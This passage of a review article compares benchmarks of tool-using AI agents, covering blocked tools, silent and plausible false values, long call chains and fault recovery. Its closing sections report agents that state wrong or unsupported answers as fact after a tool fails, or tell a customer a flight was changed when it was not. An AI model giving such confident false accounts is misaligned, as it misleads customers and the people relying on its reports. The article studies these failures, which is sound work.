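Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when tools stop working. Before a run, a program blocks some of the tools on the valid paths but always leaves at least one path open. Every model faces the same blocks. When a search would return a blocked tool, the agent gets one or more stand-ins. For a tool that looks up a refund's status, they could be:

| Kind of block | What the description promises | What the call returns |
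|---|---|---|
| Explicit | the refund's status | "error: endpoint unavailable" |
| Silent | the refund's status | "tuna" |
| Misleading | the order's status | the order's status |

An agent can recognize a misleading stand-in from its description, but the other two look just like the original tool until the agent calls them.

Liu and colleagues compared the three kinds by blocking the same tools each time and changing only the stand-ins. Every model tested this way succeeded least often with silent blocks. In runs with all three kinds, misleading stand-ins made up at most 3% of the stand-ins any model called, and GPT-5.4 never called a misleading one. Agents never passed an error message on as if it were data, but after a silent failure they used the false value as an input to a later call 42% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 56% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 76%.

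A run of the payment account task shows how this happens. GPT-5.4 had followed a valid path to the payment method and needed only the account. The first tool it tried returned an explicit error, so it sensibly tried another version of the same tool. That version returned "aaabbbundefined", and GPT-5.4 gave this as its answer, although it was clearly not a plausible account value.

Such values should be much easier to notice than a lamp price that is wrong by a few dollars. PlanBench-XL also rejects any call whose input comes from an unreliable tool, so an agent that passes on a false value gets a second warning, which a real payment system might not provide. Later experiments, such as RITE, use plausible false values.

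Blocking also lowers success rates by closing off valid paths, regardless of what the stand-ins return. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 51.90% to about 30% when roughly one valid path remained, and to 11.36% when the remaining path was always the longest one.

### Where failed runs go wrong

To find out where runs fail, Liu and colleagues classified the tool calls of four models. A call makes progress if it returns a new value that at least one valid path needs. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs and 71.3% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again.

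Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had to find the authorization status of a payment, starting from a delivery attempt. It correctly found the shipment and the order, but then looked up the order's status and answered "refunded" instead of the payment's authorization status, which was "approved".

Liu and colleagues call this pattern "irrecoverable drift", but the agent could still have recovered, because an unhelpful call changes nothing in PlanBench-XL and the values found earlier remain available. They also conclude that recovery is rare, since agents returned to a valid path in only 3.0% of the failed runs. This figure leaves out every run in which the agent left the path, returned and succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover overall.

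In failed runs without blocking, the agent had already found a tool that would have made progress before 78% of its unhelpful calls. Agents tended to choose from their latest search results, but in 45% of cases the useful tool had appeared more than two searches earlier. Forgetting can't fully explain these failures, because in 43% of cases a useful tool appeared again after the agent had gone off course, and the agent often still didn't use it.

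This is consistent with the finding that newer models do very well once they have the right tools, because in that case they have only the required ones. An agent with a useful tool in a long list of search results must still recognize, for example, that an internal review of a return brings it closer to a payment account. When Mazhar and colleagues added stand-ins to the required tools, GPT-6 Luna's success rate fell from 76% to 48%, even though it no longer had to search.

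The models also differ in how they end a failed run. Without blocking:

- GPT-5.4 said that it could not find the answer in 77% of its failures, excluding those caused by formatting errors. Its instructions had told it that every task has a solution.
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 59% of its failures, and Llama-3.3-70B in 82%.
- Gemini-3.5-Flash kept searching in 91% of its failures.

All of these count as failures in the test, but they would have different consequences in a company. An employee can take over when GPT-5.4 gives up, whereas a wrong account number may go unnoticed.

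GPT-5.4 gives up on solvable tasks, but prompting agents to continue improved most models by less than five percentage points. Liu and colleagues tested this with blocked tools. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, they told it that the answer seemed incorrect and asked it to keep exploring, up to five times. A company couldn't use this method, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

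Changing how the agent explores can help more. When several tools look suitable, BRIA tries each one in a separate copy of the conversation. The agent then compares the results and keeps only the useful ones, so failed attempts don't stay in its history. With the required tools and their stand-ins, BRIA raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate from 48% to 88%. The models and conditions differ from those in the experiment with repeated messages, but the size of the gain suggests that many of these failures are avoidable.

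### Does length itself make tasks harder?

In PlanBench-XL, success rates generally fall as the shortest valid path gets longer, and they fall faster when tools are blocked. Tasks with longer paths may also be harder for other reasons, such as involving more departments.

The experiment with the longest path controls for some of this by keeping the tasks, starting data and answers the same and changing only the remaining path. GPT-5.4's fall from about 30% to 11.36% is therefore better evidence that longer chains are harder. But a longer path also passes through less obvious records, so the number of calls may not be the only cause.

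A breakdown by Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSkiller*, shows that the effect of length depends on the domain. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, based on Qwen3-14B, on about 11,000 artificial customer-service conversations. They then grouped its τ²-Bench results by the number of tool calls:

| Domain | Fewer calls | More calls | Correlation between calls and success |
|---|---|---|---|
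| Retail | above 60% at 6–8 calls | below 20% beyond 14 | −0.69 |
| Airline | up to 80% on short tasks | near zero beyond 20 | −0.57 |
| Telecom | peak of 70% at about 8 calls | about 50–60% at 12–14 | 0.30 |

The retail result is worse than a constant error rate would predict. If an agent completes 60% of seven-call tasks and is equally reliable at every step, it should complete 36% (0.6 × 0.6) of fourteen-call tasks. Its success rate would not fall to 20% until tasks reach about 22 calls. Either the later steps are riskier, or the long tasks differ in some other way.

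Longer tasks are likely to have harder steps, as well as more of them. A retail customer whose request takes 15 calls probably wants several things done. The agent then has more policy rules to apply and more write calls to get right, and a single mistake fails the whole task.

Failure may also increase the number of calls. Sun and colleagues describe the count as the number of calls a task requires, but their chart is labeled only by tool call count. If the chart counts the calls the agent actually made, an agent that reads the wrong order and makes six calls looking for a missing item turns a short task into a long failed run. PlanBench-XL avoids this problem by grouping tasks by their shortest valid path, which is fixed before the agent starts.

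The correlations also rest on few data points. The reported p-values imply only 11 for retail and 17 for airline, presumably one for each number of calls. A group with two tasks would then count as much as a group with twenty. With little more than a hundred retail tasks in total, a few difficult tasks could easily explain the success rates for the longest runs.

In telecom, success first rises with the number of calls. Sun and colleagues suggest that long telecom runs consist of necessary routine steps, such as those for diagnosing a fault, which the model has learned well. In some short runs, the agent may also have stopped too early. The telecom numbers warrant caution because Sun and colleagues report an overall success rate of 91.2%, but no group in their breakdown exceeds 70%. An average can't be higher than its highest group, so the two results can't describe the same runs. The paper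 doesn't explain the difference.

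## Chain length, dependence between calls and diagnosis of faults: ToolBench-X

In PlanBench-XL, longer tasks usually have more calls that need earlier results, so it is hard to tell whether length or dependence causes agents to fail. ToolBench-X, which Tian and colleagues released in June 2026, includes tasks whose calls don't depend on each other. Its tools also contain faults, all of which an agent can recover from.

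The 1,106 tasks cover seven topics: commerce, data analysis, entertainment, finance, government services, health and communication. Commerce is the largest, with 234 tasks on matters such as refunds, coupons and order tracking. Later calls depend on earlier results in the 378 sequential tasks, the calls are independent in the 358 parallel tasks, and the remaining 370 tasks mix the two. Each task has one short answer, such as an amount or a date, and the agent passes only if it gives exactly that answer.

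### Five kinds of fault

Each task contains one of five kinds of fault. In the lamp shop, they could look like this:

| Fault | Example | A way to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The description asks for an order number, but the tool now expects a shipment number | Look up the shipment number and call again |
| Invocation error | The tool rejects a call because the zip code is missing | Add the zip code |
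| Execution failure | The stock look-up times out | Retry, or use another tool |
| Output drift | The price arrives as 14302 (cents) instead of $143.02 | Convert it |
| Cross-source conflict | The catalog lists the lamp at $134.02 and the price list at $143.02 | Check a third source |

To make sure every task stayed solvable, a program ran each of 1,250 candidate tasks with clean tools and then followed the expected recovery path with faulty tools. The recovery path worked in 1,142 tasks. Reviewers inspected the candidates that failed this or other checks, and repaired or removed them.

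A solvable task can still leave little room for mistakes. The agent has ten rounds, and each tool call or final answer uses one. A three-tool task therefore leaves six rounds to recover from errors, and a five-tool task leaves four.

### Accuracy by number of tools

Tian and colleagues compared twelve models on tasks with different numbers of tools. These are the results for eight of them, with the average for all twelve:

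| Model | Three or fewer (104 tasks) | Four (829 tasks) | Five or more (173 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 57.7% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.0% | 42.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.2% | 46.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.3% | 43.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen-3.0-30B | 40.4% | 41.5% | 34.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 26.9% | 20.3% | 22.0% |
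| Average of all twelve | 42% | 39% | 34% |

All twelve models did worse with five or more tools than with three or fewer, but four of them did not decline steadily. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen-3.0-30B did best with four tools, and Kimi-K2.6 did worst with four.

The groups are too uneven for such small differences to mean much. Three quarters of the tasks have exactly four tools, and a score of about 45% on the 104 shortest tasks has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. GLM-5.1's drop of 15.5 points is probably real, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop of 1.4 could easily be due to chance. The twelve declines are also not independent, because every model attempted the same tasks and would score lower on the longest ones if those were harder for a reason other than length.

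The average decline is smaller than a constant risk per call would predict. At a constant risk, an agent that completes 42% of three-tool tasks would complete about 24% of five-tool tasks, but the models averaged 34%. One likely reason is that success depends mainly on handling the task's one kind of fault, which an agent must do whether the task has three tools or five. ToolBench-X is therefore better suited to testing recovery than to measuring how ordinary mistakes add up.

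### Parallel and sequential tasks

Agents did best on parallel tasks, with an average accuracy of 42.1%, followed by mixed and then sequential tasks. For stronger models, the gap was up to fifteen percentage points. Tian and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate when calls depend on earlier results.

The simple formula for chains doesn't predict this gap, because a parallel task also needs every tool's result. Recovery could still take more calls when each call depends on the one before. If an agent notices that one of four parallel results is wrong, it can repeat that call and keep the other three results. If the first result in a sequential task is wrong, the agent may have to repeat all four calls, which is difficult within ten rounds.

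The kinds of fault may also explain part of the gap. Models averaged 58.1% on tasks with output drift but scored more than thirty points lower on tasks with invocation errors. Tian and colleagues chose a fault to fit each task's structure, so sequential tasks may have received harder faults. Replacing output drift with invocation errors in a tenth of tasks would lower average accuracy by about three points.

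Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, controlled length and dependence more directly. They generated artificial functions with meaningless names and set the number of required functions separately from the depth of the dependencies. The agent had to work out from the descriptions which function's output to pass to which other function. GPT-5, the best of the seven models, completed 72.5% of tasks with five required functions, 38.2% with ten and 15.0% with twenty. If the risk of failure per call were constant, a 72.5% completion rate at five functions would fall to about 28% at twenty, so the actual decline was steeper.

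Tasks were easier when the dependencies between calls were shallower, and also when they were more sequential. The second finding seems to contradict ToolBench-X, where sequential tasks were the hardest. But in a purely sequential chain, an agent only has to pass the latest result to the next function. When branches merge, it has to remember older results and match each one to the right input, so a chain with merging branches can be harder than a sequential one with the same number of calls.

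Models often called the right function with an old or wrong value. The functions then returned a random wrong number without an error message, so one mistake could go unnoticed and ruin the rest of the task. When Maekawa and colleagues repeated all earlier values to the agent at each step, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of values, and software can help with that.

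### Requests that combine several services

Customers often need several services at once, such as a flight, a hotel and a rental car. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues at the bank Capital One, 2026) tests agents with a simulated customer in 25 settings, of which 11 cover a single service domain and 14 combine two or more. An agent passes only if it makes every call in the reference solution with the right arguments and gets the same results.

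Success generally fell as the number of domains grew, especially from four upward. All twelve models failed every attempt in the settings with eight and eleven domains. Each of these settings has only five tasks, but each model attempted every task three times, giving 180 failed attempts per setting.

Winata and colleagues attribute the decline to larger sets of tools, longer runs and more information to track across domains. Their experiment can't separate these causes, because adding a domain increases all three. The largest tasks are also deliberately more abstract, so the agent must work out what the customer wants. Since the agent must reproduce every reference call, each additional call is another chance to fail. With eight domains, Claude Opus 4.6 made about 80% of the required calls but passed none of the tasks.

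Results for individual settings show that the number of domains is a poor guide to difficulty. The following scores are pass^3, the chance of succeeding in all three attempts, for the best model overall, Google's Gemma4-31B, and for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Setting | Tools | Gemma4-31B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 5 | 24% | 44% |
| Hotel | 7 | 40% | 8% |
| Bar | 5 | 76% | 88% |
| Flight + hotel + bar | 17 | 100% | 75% |
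| Food and dining | 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Live show + food and dining | 22 | 50% | 40% |
| Hotel + food and dining | 22 | 0% | 0% |

Gemma4-31B completed every task that combined a flight, a hotel and a bar, although it was unreliable on flights and hotels separately. The combined tasks must have been easier within each domain.

The number of tools alone doesn't explain why food and dining is so hard. Winata and colleagues suggest that the cause is its 15 tools, more than any other single domain has. But tasks that combine food and dining with live shows have 22 tools, and both models did much better on them. Tasks that combine food and dining with hotel also have 22, and no model ever passed one.

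### Separating the causes

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, separated some of these causes by keeping each task's facts and answer the same and changing one thing at a time, such as the number of tools shown or the number of calls required. The tasks involve accounting, email, files and calendars, with no injected faults. The October 2026 study tested 21 configurations, each a model with a particular provider and settings.

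Showing the agent 128 tools instead of 8 lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points, even though the list shrank to the relevant tools once the agent used one of them. When the full list stayed visible, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

Most of this loss came from a 1,024-token limit on each response. With a long list of tools, some models reached the limit before making their first call. In the six configurations with the most cut-off responses, the longer list caused a loss of 43.7 points. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, the loss shrank to 2.7 points. A company whose agent fails with many tools should therefore check the response limit before blaming the model's judgment.

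Increasing the number of required read calls from two to six had no clear effect on average, but models varied widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 30.6 points, while HY4 Preview gained 34.7.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues lengthened the chain with records that contain nothing but a pointer to the next record:

| Calls required | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% |
| 6 | 87.5% |
| 14 | 85.0% |
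| 30 | 0.0% |

Between 2 and 14 calls, each additional call lowered the success rate by only about 0.6%. Agents completed none of the 30-call tasks, though they would have completed about 77% if the decline had continued at that rate, and 69 of 80 runs exceeded the total limit of 128,000 tokens. On a separate set of 30-call tasks, having an ordinary program follow the pointers for the model raised the success rate by 96.6 percentage points and reduced token use by more than 80%.

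This experiment used only four groups of tasks, and following a pointer requires no judgment, unlike choosing the next record in PlanBench-XL. Together, the two experiments suggest that strong models can make many routine calls in a row, and that long chains are hard mainly when the agent must choose the next step or runs out of tokens.

### What agents do after a fault

In ToolBench-X, agents most often responded to the first failed call by retrying the same tool. They did this in 44–76% of cases, depending on the model, and gave up immediately in less than 12%. Their instructions to retry a failed tool or use another one probably encouraged this.

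A high retry rate did not predict success. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had the highest overall accuracy, at 51.3%, and retried often, but so did GPT-4o, which scored 35.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched tools more often and scored in between. This is probably because a retry can fix a timeout but not a missing zip code.

Tian and colleagues also classified 8,130 failed runs. In 48.6% of them, the agent kept making calls without recovering, and in 26.7% it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. The proportions differ greatly between models. GPT-4o kept making calls without recovering in about 73% of its failed runs, compared with 28% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, which stopped early in most of its failed runs.

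### Is diagnosis the main obstacle?

To find out why agents fail to recover, Tian and colleagues ran five models on 200 of the tasks. When an agent failed, they either gave it ten more rounds without further help or told it what was wrong with the tools. They also ran the same tasks with fault-free tools.

| Condition | Gain over the first attempt with faulty tools |
|---|---|
| Ten more rounds, no hint | 3.5–11.5 points |
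| A hint about the fault | 25.5–35.5 points |
| Clean tools | about 35–50 points |

GPT-5.4-Mini reached 52.0% with extra rounds and 84.0% with hints. Tian and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is diagnosing the fault, and that agents often know how to recover once they know what is wrong.

The extra rounds are a useful comparison because a second attempt at failed tasks can only raise the score, and some attempts will succeed by luck. The hints raised scores by 24–32 points more than the extra rounds did, so luck and time can't explain most of their benefit. Similarly, in PlanBench-XL, telling agents only that their answer seemed incorrect improved most models by less than five points.

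However, the hints may have revealed the remedy as well as the fault. "The price is in cents" identifies the fault but also implies that the agent should divide by 100. The published instructions also allow hints that require the agent to convert a value or fill in particular fields. Success with such a hint doesn't show that the agent could have found the remedy itself.

The instructions also limited agents without hints to one retry per failed tool. If a tool needed two retries, an agent that followed this instruction could not recover by retrying, however many rounds it had left. A hint may therefore have given the agent permission to try again, as well as information.

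The experiment shows that agents lacked information more than time, but it does not show that diagnosis is harder for them than repair. A fairer test would compare a hint that names only the kind of fault with one that also gives the remedy. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) comes closer to separating the two skills. Each task starts with a failed call and a truthful error message, and the benchmark scores error recovery separately from carrying out many steps.

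### More calls or better calls

The successful models might simply have made more calls. To test this, Tian and colleagues calculated a call expansion ratio for each model:

ratio = average over all tasks of (calls made / tools in the task)

An agent that makes five calls in a four-tool task has a call-to-tool ratio of 1.25. Across the twelve models, the correlation between this ratio and accuracy was only 0.326, so the ratio accounts for about 11% of the variation in accuracy. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.8, and the data don't rule out a substantial benefit from making more calls.

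Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had a ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o, which was much less accurate. The lower ratio does not necessarily mean greater efficiency. Every task is supposed to need all of its tools, so a ratio below 1 means the agent left out some calls. As with the turn counts in PlanBench-XL, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite's many early stops in failed runs also lower its average.

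## A wrong value that looks right: RITE

In ToolBench-X, agents did much better once they knew what was wrong with a tool. A silent error gives them no such information. PlanBench-XL included silent errors, but its blocked tools returned obvious nonsense such as "tuna". RITE uses plausible false values instead. Zhang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Tencent released it in October 2026.

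RITE's example is a user who mostly watches videos about local football. One video mentions fan tokens, which run on a blockchain. A profile tool should give the user's main interest as "local sports", but after an update that puts too much weight on one word, it returns "blockchain". That value is a valid interest in the right format, so the agent gets no warning. An agent that recommends live streams may then suggest cryptocurrency streams to this user.

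### One history in three versions

RITE uses nine e-commerce workflows, which are fixed sequences of steps that people designed and a company already runs. Many support live-stream shopping, for example by recommending products, coaching the seller or summarizing a finished session. The agent doesn't talk to a customer, so RITE tests the tool chain behind a service rather than the whole service. Zhang and colleagues construct each test as follows:

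1. Run a workflow on anonymized data from real use, with all write calls disabled, and record every call and result.
2. Choose a value that one step produces and a later step uses, such as the user's main interest.
3. Cut off the record at that value and make three copies. One keeps the correct value, one contains a plausible false value, and one contains an error message or an empty field.
4. Write a request whose answer depends on the value.
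5. Give the agent the request and one of the copies as its history, then let it continue freely for up to 25 steps.

In the football example, the three versions would be identical until the agent read "local sports", "blockchain" or an error message. If it called the profile tool again, it would get "local sports" in all three, because the tools replay their original results and the false value exists only in the history. Unrecorded calls go to the company's live tools, which the agent can only read from.

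The three versions form a matched unit. RITE has 167 units and therefore 501 instances, and ten models attempted all of them.

The models in RITE are comparable because the shared history gives them the same error, the same information and the same work ahead. In ToolBench-X, an agent meets a fault only when its own run reaches the faulty tool, and by then it may have evidence that another agent lacks, or fewer steps left. Any difference in results between the three versions in RITE must come from the altered value or from chance.

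The drawback of this control is that the agent inherits steps it did not choose, and it may trust a finished record more or less than the results of its own calls. Other researchers can't yet repeat the experiment on newer models because the code is under a company review that may take months. If the company refuses, the code will stay private.

### Success with correct, false and missing values

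With correct values, the ten models completed 71.6–82.7% of the tasks. With explicit failures they completed 50.7–56.4%, and with silent errors only 27.7–40.3%.

| Model | Silent errors noticed | Success, silent error | Success, explicit failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.6% | 40.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 26.3% | 30.2% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24.8% | 33.5% | 53.1% |
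| GLM-5.2 | 21.7% | 27.7% | 50.7% |
| Hy3 | 21.5% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.2% | 32.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.1% | 34.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.0% | 32.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 20.8% | 30.2% | 56.4% |

On average, success falls from about 79% with correct values to 54% with explicit failures and 33% with silent errors. Explicit failures lower success by about 25 points, more than half of the total loss, even though the agent gets a clear error message and could call the tool again. Silent errors, which give the agent a believable false value, lower it by another 21 points.

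Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest gap between its performance on explicit failures and on silent errors, partly because it handled silent errors best and partly because it tied for last on explicit failures.

These success rates depend heavily on the grader, the language model GLM-5. It accepts an answer only if the correct evidence or a new tool result supports every important claim. To check the grader, Zhang and colleagues had six people from a university judge 100 runs, with three people judging each. A majority of the three accepted the answer in 89 runs, while GLM-5 accepted it in 69.

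The sample included 37 runs with silent errors. The majority rejected only 11 answers in total, so it accepted at least 26 of these 37, or 70%. In the full experiment, GLM-5's success rate for silent errors was 33%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes accepted answers that were broadly relevant but incomplete. That may well be true, but the finding that silent errors halve success holds only under a strict standard. The sample also looks unusual, because GLM-5 would have been expected to accept about 53 of the 100 answers based on the main results, not 69.

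Model graders can also miss much of an error's effect. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% when measured by a program that checked the calls and values, but by only 2.5 points when the same runs were graded by a panel of three models. Those models saw a description of each task instead of the correct answer. GLM-5 had the correct evidence, so this problem should affect RITE less.

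### Noticing, fetching again and using the value

To recover from a silent error, an agent usually has to notice it, fetch the value again and use the new value correctly. Zhang and colleagues count an error as noticed if the agent says something looks wrong and then acts on it, for example by calling another tool. By this standard, agents noticed 20.8–33.6% of silent errors and 46.8–59.4% of explicit failures.

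Most runs with silent errors never got as far as a second look at the value:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent received a false value | 1,575 |
| It noticed the error | about 380 |
| It called the tool that had produced the value again | 147 |
| The tool returned the true value | 87 |

Many agents that noticed an error did not call the tool again. In 57.8% of the runs with a noticed error, the latest value from that tool was still the false one. Agents that noticed the error completed 65.5% of the tasks if they called the tool again and 38.7% if they did not. This fits the idea that a second call helps, but the comparison is not entirely fair because agents may call a tool again more often when the task is easy.

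When agents called the tool again, they got the true value in 59.2% of the runs, nearly always on the first attempt. In the other runs, the tool returned something that matched neither the true nor the false value, perhaps because the agent had changed the arguments.

Agents sometimes retrieved the right evidence but failed to use it correctly. In one run, Qwen3.6-35B had to find the last viewer comment in the opening part of a live stream. The history gave a time interval that was wrong by 140 seconds. The agent fetched the correct interval and the right comments, but then assumed that an opening lasts ten minutes and chose a much earlier comment. This assumption was understandable because the correct interval was an hour long. Other agents merged two topics after being told to choose one, or added claims that no tool had returned.

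Zhang and colleagues emphasize such failures to use recovered evidence, but these appear to be the smaller problem. Far more runs failed because the agent never fetched the value again. Agents that noticed the error and called the tool again succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with about 79% when the value was correct from the start.

In one such run, a false label misled GLM-5.2 as it decided whether to recommend finance or pet content to a user. The history listed an article the user had read as "Pet/Cat" instead of "Finance/Stocks". The agent looked at summaries of the user's videos, found comedy and daily life but no finance, and took this as support for pets. It then recommended cat food and litter boxes. The agent had reason to doubt the label, because the request mentioned the user's interest in news about CATL, a battery manufacturer, and in earning extra income with AI.

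*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that agents noticed errors more often, but under a looser standard that required only that the agent treat the result as a problem. The six models it tested did so for 91.3% of explicit failures and 58.8% of silent errors. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. RITE's main results don't include a false-alarm rate, so they can't show how often an agent doubts a correct value.

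The silent errors in that experiment barely affected the final records. The agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. A false value that an agent only reads can mislead the customer without changing any record, so a test that checks only the records will not detect the error.

### Errors by kind and position

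RITE uses six kinds of false value. In the lamp shop, they could look like this:

| Kind of error | Example | Units | Noticed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or narrow | "lighting" instead of "desk lamps" | 17 | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| Neighboring category | "floor lamps" instead of "desk lamps" | 20 | 12.1% | 19.9% |
| Shifted number | $134.02 instead of $143.02 | 32 | 34.2% | 22.4% |
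| Similar words, different meaning | "dimmable" instead of "dim" | 40 | 23.1% | 30.7% |
| Wrong attribute | The customer prefers USB, not an AC adapter | 35 | 26.8% | 47.9% |
| Similar item | The medium lamp instead of the dim one | 23 | 25.8% | 50.7% |

Wrong categories did the most damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can check a number against its source but can notice a wrong category only by considering the context. For example, "blockchain" is a plausible interest on its own, but it doesn't fit with the football videos. Shifted numbers were the easiest to notice, but agents still completed less than a quarter of the tasks containing them.

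Some false values are harmless. An average viewing time of 64 seconds instead of 77 makes no difference if the rule requires at least 60. A model judged that the false value would change the business result in 146 of the 167 units. Leaving out the other 21 hardly changed the overall results, so harmless errors don't explain how agents succeeded without fetching the value again. They presumably found the answer through other tools or from details in the request.

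RITE contains no outdated values, such as last month's price. Zhang and colleagues left them out because an agent can't recognize an old value without dated evidence. This is a significant gap for retail, where prices and stock change all the time.

The position of the error in the workflow also mattered:

| Position | Units | Noticed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 128 | 26.4% | 30.9% |
| Middle | 26 | 17.5% | 38.4% |
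| Late | 13 | 12.2% | 39.5% |

Agents noticed early errors most often but completed the fewest tasks after them. Early errors may be easier to spot because there is less history to check, but they also leave more steps for the false value to affect. In a long chain, the higher chance of detection may not make up for those extra steps.

The evidence for this is weak. Only 13 units have late errors, so a few unusual tasks could produce the whole difference. Tasks with an early cut-off were also harder even without an error. The published ratios imply that agents given correct values completed about 77% of them, compared with 84% of tasks with a late cut-off. A better test would put the same kind of error at several points in the same workflow.

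### Telling agents to check

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, the State Checker. It tells the agent to treat every tool result as possibly wrong and adds a step in which the agent considers whether to verify each result before using it. Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 repeated 81 of the units with the State Checker.

With the State Checker, all three models noticed more errors and re-fetched more values. GLM-5.2 called the original tool more than three times as often as before. Success rates rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks than it had without the checker.

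Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is using the evidence. Another likely reason is that noticing an error without calling the tool again helps little. Across all models, agents that did this succeeded 38.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 already succeeded 40.3% of the time on silent errors overall. Chance may also have hidden a small gain, since each unit accounts for more than a percentage point.

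In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted false information into the results of web searches, code and summaries by other models. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning and even stated the right answer, then gave the user the false one, usually without a warning. On average, 14 models adopted 68.0% of the plausible false search results. Claude Opus 4.8 and three other strong models adopted about half.

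The form of the instruction seems to matter. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, adding one line that asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result had no clear effect on whether they noticed errors. The State Checker, which adds a separate step, did increase noticing. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify results reduced the use of false information from all three tools. However, the models could answer many of the questions in that study without a tool, which they can't do when asked about a customer's order.

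Software can do some of the checking instead. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns rules from correct data, such as which order statuses exist. When a result breaks a rule, the program adds a warning and a list of tools that could help. On 50 τ-bench retail tasks, each with two kinds of silent error, DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 41% to 55%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 12 percentage points.

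In an experiment outside τ-bench, the warning did not help without the list of tools, and restoring the list raised success by 11.4 points. This fits the results from RITE, where agents that noticed an error often failed to return to its source.

The program has trouble catching the errors that do the most damage in RITE. Among errors modeled on real incidents, it caught 25 of the 30 that broke a rule about structured values but only 6 of the 27 that put a wrong value inside plausible text. For example, a rule that lists valid interests would accept "blockchain" even when it is the wrong value.

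### Whether the agent could have known

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that fault tests often confuse using a false value with ignoring evidence that it is false. To show that an agent ignored such evidence, a test must establish that the agent saw it before first using the false value.

They tested five models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, in 1,191 runs with faults. In one kind of fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main analysis of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs:

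| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before relying on the false report | 17 |
| Afterward | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Only the 17 runs show an agent disregarding evidence it had. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false report in all 30 runs, but it never read the reservation again, so its score doesn't measure how it treats contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 runs and relied on the false report only once.

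Small details of the software affected this behavior. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61. They relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76.

They also separate avoiding an error from correcting it later. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer believed the false report by the end. But by then it had already told the customer that the flight was changed, or acted on that belief in some other way, and correcting the belief does not undo those actions.

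RITE partly answers this objection. Calling the original tool again with the same arguments returns the true value, so contrary evidence is always available, and RITE records whether the agent made such a call and what it got back. But in about nine out of ten runs with silent errors, the agent never made the call, which shows that agents rarely look for contrary evidence, not that they ignore it. For the 87 runs in which the true value came back, Zhang and colleagues don't report whether it arrived before the agent first relied on the false one.

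RITE is also easier than many real failures because the true value is guaranteed to be available. In the football example, an update caused the wrong label, so the real profile tool would return "blockchain" every time. The agent would need another source, such as the list of videos the user had watched. Zhang and colleagues leave such lasting faults to future work.

### Confident answers after a tool has failed

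An agent that can't get the data it needs may admit this or give an answer anyway. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) measured how often each happens. Four agents worked with files, databases and web requests on 30 tasks, none of them specific to retail. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to DeepSeek-V4. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 6% to 26% of their runs, depending on the agent.

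The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended this way, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access to a file. In 78.1% of the denied-access runs, the agent failed honestly, usually by reporting the problem.

Kaynar and colleagues then made a comparison much like RITE's, in which the same tool failed at the same point and only its reply changed:

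| Reply | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

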